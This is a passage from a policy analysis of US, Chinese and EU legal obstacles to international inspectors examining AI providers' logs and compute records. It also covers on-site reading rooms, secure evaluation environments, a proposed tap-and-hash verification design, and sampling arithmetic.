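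The argument is convincing for virus scanning but weaker for AI training. A company that trains a future model on its customers' conversations is doing more than processing data for those customers. Many business contracts prohibit such training, so the Stored Communications Act (SCA) may protect a firm's prompts more clearly than a private person's.

The inference log also has weaker protection than the chat history that a user can reopen. The company stores the history for the user, but it may keep the log, a second copy of the same words, to investigate abuse and fix faults. A company could argue from the wording of the Act that the ban does not cover this second copy, though a court might reject that argument.

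Snap and Meta took the case to the California Supreme Court, and it is still pending there according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025). The Chamber, which represents businesses, has asked the court to reject the theory, as have digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Even a ruling for Pina would not bind federal courts on the meaning of a federal statute, so a company that relied on it to show inspectors its logs could face lawsuits from its users in those courts.

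#### Services that are not public

The ban covers only services offered to the public. A chatbot that anyone can sign up for meets this condition, as does a cloud service open to any paying business, but a model that a developer runs only for its own staff does not. A data centre that a landlord builds for a single AI developer might not meet it either, but even if it did, that developer could consent to an inspection.

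### How the Act treats each record

Whether the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers a record can depend on who holds it. A developer that trains a model on its own chips can show inspectors the configuration without violating the SCA, because the file is not a customer's communication. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud provider holds the developer's configuration, code and model weights as a customer's content. Pell and Salgado count all the data that an organisation uploads to a cloud service as content. The provider would need the developer's consent to show these files to inspectors, which a developer that supports the agreement could easily give.

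| Record | Holder | Position under the SCA |
|---|---|---|
| Training configuration, compute logs, data batches, checkpoints | The developer that ran the training | Outside the Act, except perhaps for users' conversations in the training data |
| The same records | A cloud provider that rented out the chips | Content; the provider needs the customer's consent or another exception |
| Logs of a company's own agents | The company | Outside the Act, unless the agents handled customers' messages |
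| Customers' prompts and replies | A public chatbot company or cloud provider | Probably content, which the provider may not disclose to anyone without an exception |
| Account details, session times, usage per customer | A public chatbot company or cloud provider | Non-content records; the ban covers disclosure only to US federal and state bodies |
| Total chip-hours of a shared cluster | The developer or cloud provider | Outside the Act, because the figure does not concern a particular customer |

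Agent logs are therefore much easier to disclose under the Stored Communications Act (SCA) than under a company's own trade secret rules, but this depends on where the agents run. If a company's researchers use another developer's model, that developer has a log of their prompts, and the SCA probably protects it.

### Foreign inspectors and customer records

The SCA is stricter about disclosing non-content records to American officials than to foreign ones. It prohibits a provider from divulging customer records to a "governmental entity", which the U.S. Code defines as a department or agency of the United States, a state or a political subdivision of a state. Foreign ministries and international organisations do not fit that definition.

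Suppose a cloud company wants to show, under an arms control agreement, that a customer rented 20,000 chips in March for an approved project. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) would let it volunteer the customer's records to Chinese or international inspectors, but not to the US Department of Commerce. The 1986 law makes this distinction because its purpose, according to a US House committee report, was to limit the government's access to digital communications.

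A 2018 amendment makes the conclusion less certain. It added an exception that lets providers give customer records to foreign governments under certain agreements, which would have been unnecessary if providers could already give such records to any foreign government. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant. Still, the company probably has the better argument because the definition is explicit. Other laws, especially those on data reaching China, may prohibit the disclosure anyway.

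Including an American official in a foreign inspection team could therefore change what the law requires. If the official saw the same customer records as the foreign inspectors, the provider would also be disclosing them to a governmental entity, and the official's agency would need the customer's consent or the powers in section 2703. A US regulator that inspected companies and reported only its conclusions abroad would face the same requirement, even though that arrangement otherwise intrudes least on privacy.

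For prompts and replies, the inspector's nationality makes no difference, because the ban on disclosing content covers everyone.

### Consent through terms of service

A provider may disclose content with the "lawful consent" of the person who sent it, or of the subscriber to a remote computing service. Getting this consent is the simplest way to permit inspections of future conversations without a new law.

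Consent is much easier to obtain under the SCA than under the GDPR. The SCA does not require a company to offer an equivalent service to users who refuse, so a chatbot company could make inspection a condition of using its product. One person's consent is also enough, so a man who asks a chatbot about his sister's illness can consent to the disclosure of the prompt without consulting her. A business that subscribes to a cloud service can probably consent for its employees.

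The terms would have to be specific. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a Wiretap Act lawsuit over Gmail, because Google had not clearly told users in its policies that it would scan their messages to build advertising profiles. Users would probably not learn from a clause about sharing data "to comply with legal obligations" that a foreign official might read a random sample of their chats. A company would do better to identify the inspectorate, describe the sampling and say what inspectors may do with the text.

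New terms would not clearly allow a company to disclose conversations users had before accepting those terms. A company might also hesitate to use a disclosure clause if its competitors did not, since customers who care about secrecy would leave. Customers doing forbidden work would have the strongest reason to move to a provider outside the agreement.

A government could require large cloud customers to consent to disclosure as a condition of a licence to train or run certain models. Civil litigation provides a partial precedent. Colorado Lawyer describes cases in which courts could not compel a provider to disclose messages but ordered a party to the lawsuit to consent to their release. A licensing rule would work for a few hundred developers but would not cover the millions of people who use their chatbots.

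### Tapping live traffic

An inspectorate that installs devices on a data centre's network captures messages before they become stored records. Under the Wiretap Act, intentionally intercepting electronic communications is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, unless an exception applies. To *intercept* means to acquire the content of a communication with a device.

A network tap that sends out only fingerprints may still acquire the content of communications, because it has to take in the traffic to calculate the fingerprints. A user could argue that the device acquired the content when it took in the traffic, even if it deleted the text a millisecond later and nobody read it. The inspectorate could reply that it has not acquired a message if it holds only a fingerprint from which it cannot recover the message. The statute does not settle the matter, and an operator facing a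 criminal penalty would be unwise to rely on the inspectorate's argument alone.

Consent is a safer basis. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) allows an interception if one party to the communication consents beforehand, unless the interception is meant to further a crime or a civil wrong. A developer has a good argument that it is a party to the traffic between its users and its chatbot, so it could consent to inspectors intercepting that traffic. The same argument applies to traffic between chips in its own training cluster.

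A cloud provider is not a party to the traffic between its customers and their users, so it would need consent from each customer whose traffic the tap could capture. A single refusal on a shared connection might stop the whole scheme. Providers may also intercept messages when necessary to run their service or protect their property. Ordinary network maintenance qualifies, but a device that serves an international inspectorate probably does not.

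### CLOUD Act agreements

The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that US authorities can compel a provider to disclose data that it stores abroad. It also created a way for foreign governments to get data directly from American companies. If a country has an agreement with the US under the Act, the SCA no longer bars a provider from answering that country's orders, though this exception does not require the provider to answer. The first two agreements were with the United Kingdom and Australia.

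These agreements are designed for criminal investigations. Under section 2523 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, each order must concern serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and rest on credible facts. A judge or another independent authority must be able to review it. A request for a random sample of an inference log would not meet these requirements, because it names no specific person, account or device and is not based on suspicion of a crime.

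The foreign government also may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. Companies could hide activity from an inspectorate that left these people out, just as they could from one that left out European users. The government also may not issue an order to obtain information for a third government, so a group of states that inspect together could not get its information through one member's agreement. An international organisation could not sign such an agreement, because the law provides only for agreements with foreign governments.

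China would be very unlikely to qualify for such an agreement. The attorney general, with the secretary of state's consent, must certify that the other country's law strongly protects privacy and civil liberties. The factors include fair trials, freedom of expression and limits on arbitrary detention. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement.

An inspection agreement could still adapt some of the safeguards for inspectors, whose sample will be almost entirely irrelevant conversations. The foreign government must promptly review what it receives, keep unread messages on a secure system open only to trained staff, and seal or delete irrelevant material. It must also let the US check its compliance periodically, and the certification must be renewed every five years.

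### Other federal and state laws

Laws on particular industries can add restrictions. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors. It does not cover a chatbot company merely because a user describes an illness. If a hospital sends patient records to a cloud model, the model's provider may disclose them only as its contract and HIPAA allow. Banks and schools have their own privacy laws. If a company shares users' chats after promising not to, the Federal Trade Commission could also take action against it for deceiving them.

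State wiretap laws can be stricter than the federal one. California generally requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation, so a network tap that a developer permits might comply with federal law but violate California's. California also has an electronic communications privacy act, which restricts access by state authorities. In a brief in the Pina case, the ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued that this act would not protect Californians adequately if the SCA stopped covering companies like Meta.

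### What Congress could change

Congress added a narrow exception to the SCA in 2003 for reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private non-profit organisation, and another in 2018 for foreign governments with CLOUD Act agreements. Each took up a single numbered paragraph. A tenth exception could let providers show a named inspectorate a random sample of prompts and replies solely to check which model had answered.

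The exception would need to limit the size of the sample, attempts to identify users, and sharing of the text with intelligence services. Ohm's proposal for searches across all users could serve as a model because it would put judges in charge of the procedure and cap the number of people a provider could identify to the police.

An exception would permit companies to cooperate but not require them to. A company with something to hide could still refuse, citing its users' privacy, so Congress would also have to impose a duty to disclose. That duty would have to satisfy the constitutional limits on searches, even if the people reading the logs were foreign.

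Congress would also have to amend the Wiretap Act for inspectors to use network taps on shared cloud connections. There is precedent for this, since Congress amended both statutes together in 2018. It could also let American officials join an inspection team by allowing providers to give them the same customer records that foreign inspectors see.

Congress could also settle whether the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers AI. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes a modern definition of "processing services" and a single rule requiring the government to get a warrant to compel disclosure of any content. If Congress adopted a definition that clearly included chatbots, companies would lose most of the arguments they have under the current Act for showing logs to inspectors. Supporters of inspections would therefore want the same bill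 to include an exception for inspections and a clause overriding conflicting state laws. Without that clause, a Californian could sue under state law over a network tap that federal law allowed.

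## US and Chinese rules against data reaching the other country

Even if Congress amended the Stored Communications Act (SCA) to allow inspections, an American developer might still not be allowed to show its logs to Chinese officials. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted how Americans' data may reach China. Since 2021, Chinese law has required official approval before data stored in China goes to foreign courts or law enforcement. Both governments wrote these rules to protect national security as well as privacy, so the rules obstruct inspections by a rival country more than inspections by a neutral body.

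According to the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), privacy law lets people control their own data, whereas the new rule addresses a collective risk that arises when many people and companies each choose to share theirs. The department therefore refused to make an exception for people who consent, so a clause in a chatbot's terms of service that might satisfy the SCA does not exempt the provider from this rule.

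The rule covers data in any format, even if a company has anonymised or encrypted it, because a foreign government might combine it with other data and identify the people in it.

### Whose access the American rule restricts

The rule is the core of the Data Security Program, which the Department of Justice's *Data Security* page compares to export controls. The rule's text, in the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, lists six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It restricts access by their governments and by "covered persons". Covered persons include companies based in those countries or with at least half their ownership there, people who mainly live there, and foreigners who work for any of the six governments.

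A Chinese official who inspects logs from abroad is plainly a covered person. Having her inspect them at a data centre in Virginia instead would do little to help the company. She would technically stop being a covered person there, because the rule counts anyone in the United States as a US person, but she would still be acting for the Chinese government, and the rule prohibits arranging a visit to evade it.

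An international organisation in Vienna would normally not be a covered person, and neither would a Chinese citizen who lived in Vienna and worked only for the organisation. An inspector on loan from a Chinese ministry probably would be one. An agreement could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring inspectors to leave their governments' service.

The rule applies to "bulk" sensitive data about Americans. The thresholds for "bulk" count everything that one company has given the same foreign recipient over the past 12 months.

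| Kind of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Locations precise to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with an email address and an IP address | 100,000 people |

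Suppose Chinese inspectors want 30,000 randomly sampled prompts a month. If 20,000 of the prompts come from different Americans and 5% of those reveal something about the writer's health, each sample contains health data on 1,000 Americans. The eleventh monthly sample would take the total past 10,000.

The company might reach the limit much sooner. When a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest of their limits applies. If a few users had also typed in their exact locations, the limit could fall to 1,000 people, and the second sample would exceed it.

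The company could argue that the rule doesn't cover prompts, because it excludes "personal communications" that transfer nothing of value. It is unclear whether the definition of that term includes chats with a machine. Chip-hour totals and other trade secrets that do not relate to an individual are more clearly outside the rule.

### Whether an inspection is a covered transaction

Even for bulk data, the main restrictions apply only if a covered person gets access to it through data brokerage or a vendor, employment or investment agreement. The rule prohibits data brokerage outright, which means selling data, licensing access to it, or a similar commercial transaction. It allows the three kinds of agreement if the company follows federal security requirements designed to keep the covered person from seeing usable data. For bulk genomic and similar data, it prohibits brokerage and all three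 kinds of agreement.

An inspection that nobody pays for is probably not a covered transaction. The Department of Justice explained that its rule reaches only dealings that involve payment or other valuable consideration. In one of its examples, an American researcher shares bulk genetic data with a colleague in a country of concern to write a paper together. The rule doesn't cover this, because no money or other valuable consideration changes hands. It would cover the sharing if a university in that country gave the American a grant on condition that she share the data.

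A developer would resemble the first researcher if it showed its logs to Chinese inspectors because an agreement required it, and would be closer to the second if it did so in return for permission to sell its models in China.

Using a private auditor would be harder. If the developer paid a Chinese firm to check its logs, the contract would be a vendor agreement, and the security requirements would stop the auditors from reading the prompts they were hired to check.

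The department's answer to a comment about clinical trials suggests that it does not regard regulators' inspections as automatically outside the rule. The commenter asked it to confirm that Chinese and other regulators could see identifiable patient data when they inspect trials. The department replied that its exemption for drug approvals would generally not cover such data, and it was not convinced that a broad exemption for these regulators would deal adequately with the security risk. It did not explain which of the four kinds of dealing such an inspection would involve.

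US rules allow an American bank with a branch in China to give a Chinese regulator its records on Americans who use the branch, because answering regulators is an ordinary part of banking. AI companies have no similar exemption.

A developer can ask the department for an advisory opinion, but only about a real transaction with named parties. Asking would be sensible, since a wilful violation can carry a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

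The department treats access by a country of concern as equivalent to export, and access includes merely being able to view the data. For this reason, it rejected a commenter's proposal to distinguish viewing research data from copying it. Letting inspectors study the logs on a system that prevents copying would therefore not help.

Model checkpoints can raise the same problem as logs. One example in the rule is a chatbot that can reproduce the health records in its training data. Licensing it to covered persons is prohibited data brokerage if the developer should have known that those persons could extract the records. If the model cannot reveal the data, the rule does not apply, though export controls still might. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the US government used export regulations in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using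 Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

#### The separate ban on data brokers

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 prohibits data brokers from giving Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies those countries control. It applies to any amount of data and counts private messages as sensitive, which the Justice Department's rule does not.

The Act defines a data broker as a company that makes data available in exchange for something of value, without having collected it directly from the people it describes. A chatbot developer collects prompts directly from its users, so it is not a broker of what they write about themselves. A cloud provider does not collect its customers' data directly from the people it describes, but it is still not a broker if it receives nothing of value for showing the data to inspectors. The Act is therefore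 a small obstacle to unpaid inspections. It would be a serious obstacle to a scheme that paid companies to take part, because the Act has no system of licences.

Political pressure favors stricter enforcement. Dagher's *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (September 2026) urged the US government to use existing law to stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese laboratories. Officials who share his concern would hesitate to let Chinese inspectors open a developer's data batches.

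### How the US government could permit inspections

The rule exempts from its prohibitions the official business of the US government, the authorised activities of its agencies, and transactions under an agreement with the government. If the Commerce Department signed an agreement with a developer that provided for Chinese inspectors to see a sample, the disclosure would be exempt. The agreement would have to cover the disclosure itself. In one of the rule's examples, a federal grant pays only for a laboratory's equipment, so the laboratory is not exempt when it later shares genetic data with a covered person.

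Another exemption covers data that a company shares because federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises it. The rule lists qualifying agreements, including several with China on customs, criminal evidence, tax, and science and technology. The list is not exhaustive, so an agreement on AI inspections could qualify without a change to the rule. Some of the listed agreements never went to the Senate as treaties, which suggests the president could conclude an inspection agreement alone.

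But the agreement would have to provide for sharing data. The Department of Justice does not accept trade agreements that merely promote the free flow of data. A joint summit statement or a voluntary agreement among companies would probably not be enough either.

If Congress added an exception to the SCA authorising companies to show prompts to Chinese inspectors, the federal law exemption from the Justice Department's Data Security Program would also apply. But an exemption from the program does not let a company disclose content that the SCA protects.

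Without an agreement or a new law, a company can apply for a licence. The Justice Department needs the consent of the State, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, and aims to reply within 45 days of receiving all the information it needs. It can also issue a general licence that covers every developer. It may revoke either kind at any time, so an inspection system that depended on licences could stop whenever relations between the US and China worsened.

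The Department of Justice lists only one amendment to these provisions among its current documents. *Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, from April 2025, corrected a cross-reference.

### China's approval requirement

Article 41 of China's Personal Information Protection Law bars companies from giving personal data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement agency without approval from Chinese authorities. In the translation in Prighter's *Chapter III (Art. 38 - 43)*, the "competent authorities" handle requests from these agencies under Chinese law and China's treaties, or on the principle of equality and reciprocity.

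Article 36 of the Data Security Law, also from 2021, applies the same rule to data of every kind. A company in China therefore needs approval before it gives a foreign law enforcement body even the total chip-hours of a cluster, which the European and American rules barely restrict. A company that violates Article 36 risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the loss of its business licence.

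The Chinese rules apply to data stored in China, whereas the American Data Security Program applies only to Americans' data, wherever it is stored. A Chinese developer that keeps its foreign users' conversations in Singapore could therefore show them to American inspectors without approval under either article. The Data Security Program does not stop an American developer from showing Chinese inspectors Brazilians' prompts.

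#### Whether an inspectorate is a law enforcement body

Neither law defines "law enforcement". The Chinese word for it commonly includes the work of administrative regulators as well as the police. A US Commerce Department official who checks whether a company has broken AI rules would very likely count as law enforcement.

An international organisation has a better argument that the articles do not cover it, because they refer to foreign agencies and an organisation that includes China as a member is not obviously foreign. If it only reports its findings and cannot punish anyone, it also does not enforce law in the ordinary sense. But its reports might lead the US to impose sanctions on the company, and a Chinese authority could decide that the organisation was collecting evidence for American law enforcement, so a cautious company would still ask for approval. Similar uncertainty contributed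 to the long dispute over American inspections of Chinese audit firms.

Even if the inspectorate is not a law enforcement body, China's ordinary rules on sending data abroad apply. According to a translation on CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights law, data that must be stored in China can be sent abroad only after a security assessment by the national cyberspace authority. The authority counts letting someone abroad view data stored in China as an export. Under rules from 2024, most companies need an assessment once, in a calendar year, they have sent abroad sensitive personal data on 10,000 people or other personal data on a million. If a company sent abroad a sample of 30,000 prompts each month, and 5% of them contained sensitive data, each about a different person, it would pass the 10,000 threshold with its seventh sample of the year.

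Below those limits, a company can generally use a certification or a standard contract. The contract requires the recipient to accept supervision by the Chinese regulator, which no US agency is likely to do.

#### Important data and state secrets

Sending any amount of "important data" out of China requires a security assessment. Chinese law defines this as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaked, which is broad enough to include the prompts of a power company or a military supplier. Since 2024, however, a company has not had to seek an assessment on this ground unless the authorities have told it that its data is important or have published a notice classifying the data that way. A developer could therefore begin by checking its customers against the published notices.

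State secrets are a harder problem. China's revised state secrets law, which took effect in May 2024, forbids sending them abroad without approval. If officials use a developer's chatbot in their work, a random sample of its log may contain a secret that the developer cannot recognise. Excluding government accounts from the sample would create a loophole, as excluding European users would. The US has the same problem with classified work, so both countries might prefer to run such work on separate clusters with their own inspection rules.

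#### Who would approve

Articles 41 and 36 do not name the competent authority. The Ministry of Justice normally handles foreign requests for evidence in criminal cases, and the Cyberspace Administration assesses data exports, but neither clearly has authority to decide on AI inspections. The Asia Society lists the industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security ministries among the other bodies with an interest in frontier AI, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. A developer might need several approvals and have no way of knowing when it had them all. An agreement could solve this by requiring each government to name one office.

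Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law also allows companies to send personal data abroad under the terms of China's international agreements on such transfers. Regulations in force since January 2025 let companies send personal data abroad when they must do so to meet a legal obligation. A Chinese law that implemented an inspection agreement could create that obligation.

China's detailed rules on certification and its revised Cybersecurity Law both took effect on 1 January 2026, but neither removed the approval requirement in Articles 41 and 36.

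### The same request in both countries

Suppose the US and China have no agreement on inspections. Chinese officials ask a developer in California for 30,000 sampled prompts, and American officials ask a developer in Hangzhou for the same number. Both developers want to cooperate.

The Californian company can make a good case that the Data Security Program does not apply to a single unpaid disclosure, but the SCA probably still prohibits it from handing over the prompts. It could give the officials its total chip-hours without anyone's permission. The company in Hangzhou cannot lawfully give the Americans either the prompts or the totals until a Chinese authority approves.

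| | Developer in California | Developer in Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Who can authorise the disclosure? | For the Data Security Program, the Justice Department by licence, another agency by agreement, or the president by international agreement; for the SCA, Congress | The "competent authority", which the law does not name |
| How quickly? | The Justice Department aims for 30 days for an opinion and 45 for a licence; Congress has no deadline | No deadline for requests from foreign law enforcement; 45 working days for an ordinary export assessment, which the regulator can extend |
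| May the company agree on its own? | To totals, yes; to prompts, probably not, because of the SCA | No |
| Does users' consent help? | Under the SCA, but not under the Data Security Program | Not with the approval requirement |

The Department of Justice calls its own rule "considerably less onerous" than China's. The department is not a neutral judge, but the comparison supports it on this point. Companies can decide for themselves about anything outside the American rule's categories, whereas under the Chinese articles they have no discretion once a foreign law enforcement body requests data.

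China's system may nevertheless be quicker once its leaders want inspections. A Chinese authority could approve the request under the principle of reciprocity without new legislation, whereas Congress would have to amend the SCA before anyone on the American side could hand over prompts. Reciprocity also gives China a legal reason to withhold approval until its inspectors receive the same access in California. If China did this for prompts, neither inspection could begin until Congress acted. The two governments could start sooner with chip-hours and other totals, which the Californian company can already disclose and a Chinese authority could approve in return.

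## Inspecting logs without letting them leave the data centre

Chip-hours and other totals cannot show which model answered a prompt or what a customer wanted from it. Finding that out requires examining log entries, but the entries can stay in the data centre. In *on-site-only review*, inspectors read the records at the company's premises and take no copy away. In a *secure evaluation environment*, an isolated computer system examines the records and releases only an agreed result, such as "no violation found". Reading records on the premises protects users better than handing over a file, but mostly the same legal rules apply to both. A system that releases only the agreed result has a stronger legal position, but for AI logs it exists only as a draft design.

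### People reading logs on the premises

#### Whether looking counts as disclosure

The GDPR's definition of processing includes consulting data and making it available, so a company needs a lawful basis to show an inspector a user's prompt on a screen, just as it would to email her the file. If she works for a foreign authority that asked a company in the EU to show it the log, Article 48 also applies. The EDPB interprets that article as covering "every possible way" of making personal data accessible to such an authority, so it applies even if the data stays on the company's own screen.

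Whether the reading is also a transfer depends on who employs the inspector. Suppose a US agency sends an employee to a data centre in Frankfurt to read a company's logs. The company is subject to the GDPR and is showing the data to someone outside the company, so the only open question is whether the recipient is outside the EU. The EDPB treats employees as part of their employer wherever they travel. In one of its examples, an employee of a Polish company opens the company's files on a business trip outside the EU, and this is not a transfer because he is still part of the company. By the same reasoning, the inspector in Frankfurt is still part of an agency in Washington, so letting the inspector read the logs would be a transfer.

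A cautious company would assume that it needs a ground for the transfer, because none of the EDPB's examples covers a visiting inspector. The company could argue that the transfer rules protect data that leaves the EU's legal framework, and that data shown on a screen in Frankfurt stays within it. But the inspector takes home what she has read, and no German regulator can supervise what her agency does with it. The EDPB lists the difficulty of enforcing the GDPR abroad among the concerns behind its location criterion.

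A European audit firm might solve this problem. Its staff could read the log in Frankfurt without any transfer, and the firm could then report its conclusions abroad, provided the report contained no personal data. Using inspectors from an international organisation would not help, because showing them the data is a transfer wherever they are.

The Stored Communications Act is simpler and less helpful. A company that shows a prompt to an inspector divulges it, even if she only reads it on a screen. The Act has no general test of proportionality, so holding the inspection in a guarded room without phones does not make the disclosure lawful. The company still needs the user's consent or another exception.

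#### What a reading room improves

If the inspectorate never receives the log files, it has none to secure, delete or lose. Hackers who broke into its offices would find reports instead of thousands of conversations. When the inspectors work for a rival state, the main danger is that an intelligence service will compare the whole sample with border records or intercepted traffic, which it could not do without the files.

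These improvements matter under the GDPR because EU law requires considering whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. A law that let inspectors read a small sample on the premises would be easier to defend as proportionate than one that let them take it away. The same test can also limit the inspectorate, because once inspectors can do a particular check in a reading room, a company will find it hard to argue that sending them a copy is necessary.

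#### What inspectors can still take with them

An inspector cannot memorise 3,200 prompts but can remember a name, a diagnosis or a short chemical formula. An inspector who had read the island vet's prompt about her tremor just once could still identify her.

Inspectors can take whole prompts out of the data centre in their notes if nobody checks them, but a company that checks the notes learns what the inspectors suspect. The inspectors could limit their notes to entry numbers and conclusions, and a neutral official could check that the notes contain no text from the logs.

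The inspectors' findings may also be disputed. Suppose they report that a customer was designing a toxin, the company denies it, and the other government asks to see the conversation. If the evidence can never leave the room, that government can't check either account. A hash commitment helps. The inspectorate keeps a hash of the log entry, the company keeps the entry itself, and a tribunal can later open the entry and check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it.

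At a minute per entry, one person needs 53 hours to read 3,200 entries and 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to read 30,000. An inspector also cannot tell by reading which model wrote a reply. To find that out, she needs a computer to replay the prompt, and both sides have to decide who supplies and controls that computer.

### Secure rooms already in use

#### Training data in copyright cases

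Lawyers who sue AI companies have had to inspect training data that the companies consider a trade secret. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors that included the comedian Sarah Silverman agreed that the authors' representatives would examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They could not bring phones or cameras into the room. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

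In the New York case, OpenAI let the news publishers search its training data on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of these machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure and file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to show where OpenAI had used their articles. The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested.

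An inspectorate should expect similar accidents, and in a dispute between rival states few people would readily believe they were accidental. The inspectorate would need to keep its working files where the company could not alter them, and the company would need to be sure that those files contained no user data.

The copyright cases are an easier setting for inspection than an AI agreement, because the data came largely from published books and web pages and a judge could punish any lawyer who broke the rules.

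#### Researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Under Article 40, independent researchers can get access to data from the largest ones to study risks such as election interference. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, vets the researchers and sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers may use it.

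The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lets the coordinator require a secure processing environment, in which researchers analyse the data without receiving it. The company or a third party can run the environment. The operator must give each researcher a separate login, restrict them to the data in the request, minimise the risk of unauthorised copying, and record who did what. The researchers must also have enough computing power, and the company may not restrict their analytical tools unless the request specifies the restriction. An inspectorate would want both guarantees before agreeing to work on somebody else's machines.

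The regulation also deals with the GDPR in a few lines. It states that Article 40 creates a legal obligation for the company, which is the lawful basis for giving access, and that the regulation meets the requirements of the substantial public interest exception for sensitive data. An AI inspection law could copy this approach. Even with a secure environment, the company still needs a ground for transfer if giving access involves a transfer outside the EU, and the coordinator must state this in the request.

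A company can ask the coordinator to change a request if access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The Commission considers that commercial concerns should normally lead to stricter conditions of access and should not automatically justify a refusal. An inspection agreement could treat objections from AI companies the same way.

So far, the procedure has been slow. A coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether to issue a request, and can take longer in justified cases. Brandstätter reported in May, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), that researchers had filed almost 50 requests since October 2025 and that none had yet obtained access. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), a research team describes its own rejected request. An inspectorate that needed a new sample every day could not seek approval for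 each one and would need a standing authorisation.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, is therefore subject to the duty in Article 40 of the DSA to give access to data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) put the deadline for such duties at four months after designation, which for ChatGPT is the end of December. Researchers may then ask for records of people's searches. Article 40 would not let an arms control inspectorate do the same, because it provides access for research on risks within the EU and for enforcing the DSA. But it may provide the first practical experience of outsiders analysing a chatbot's records inside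 a secure environment.

### Letting machines read the logs

A more ambitious method keeps people from reading the text at all. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system for two rival states that do not trust each other's hardware. Cankaya calls the draft design his current best idea, asks experts to point out mistakes, and considers the analysis of possible attacks underdeveloped. Nobody has deployed the system, and some of its components do not exist yet.

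The paper's premise is that totals are too coarse, because a company could stay within a limit on training compute and still run an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The system therefore records evidence of every piece of work the chips do and later examines a random sample.

1. **Capture.** Network taps sit on the links between groups of AI chips and the outside world. A user's request passes through a tap on its way in, and the reply passes through on its way out, mixed with file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' traffic. The tap is deliberately simple. It cannot run new software or interpret what it sees.

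2. **Hash commitment.** The tap calculates a hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate. The company receives the same signal through a splitter in the optical fibre, recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, and so confirms that the tap sent nothing else. The company keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what it claims each stretch of traffic contains.

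3. **Random challenge.** At some later time, the inspectorate picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into the evaluation environment, which is inside the company's own data centre. The company must supply the matching traffic, along with the technical details for a replay, such as the chip type and the batch size.

4. **Re-execution.** At least three separate computer systems receive the same data. The company trusts one of them, the inspectorate another, and a third party the last. Each checks that the data matches the hashes, replays the prompt and compares the result with the logged reply. Software then screens the conversation for forbidden uses.

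5. **Minimal output.** The three systems compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree. If they find no problem, the output might be only the list of hashes that the inspectorate challenged. If they find one, it might point to the hashes of the suspicious data. Both sides see every message that leaves.

The company fails the challenge if a record is missing or altered. If the replay gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the three systems disagree.

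Replaying a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complex for either side to check for hidden flaws. In the design, each side uses a small, simple computer to supervise an untrusted powerful one. The small computer supplies the prompt but withholds the logged reply, so a corrupted machine has no access to the text it would need to fake a match.

The idea of a computer that processes secret data and releases only a verdict comes from nuclear arms control. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passes. But warhead inspectors have one fixed question, whereas inspectors under an AI agreement might need to find out what millions of different conversations were for. Researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded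 only with extremely simple chips. His design therefore requires both sides to trust only parts they can inspect physically, such as the fibre splitters.

### How many records the machines must open

The earlier formula for catching misreported records works for any kind of violation. If a fraction *f* of the records breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one violation is

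1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

For a 95% chance, (1 − *f*)^*n* must equal 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*). When *f* is small, this is very close to 3/*f*.

| Share of records that break the rules | Records to check for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
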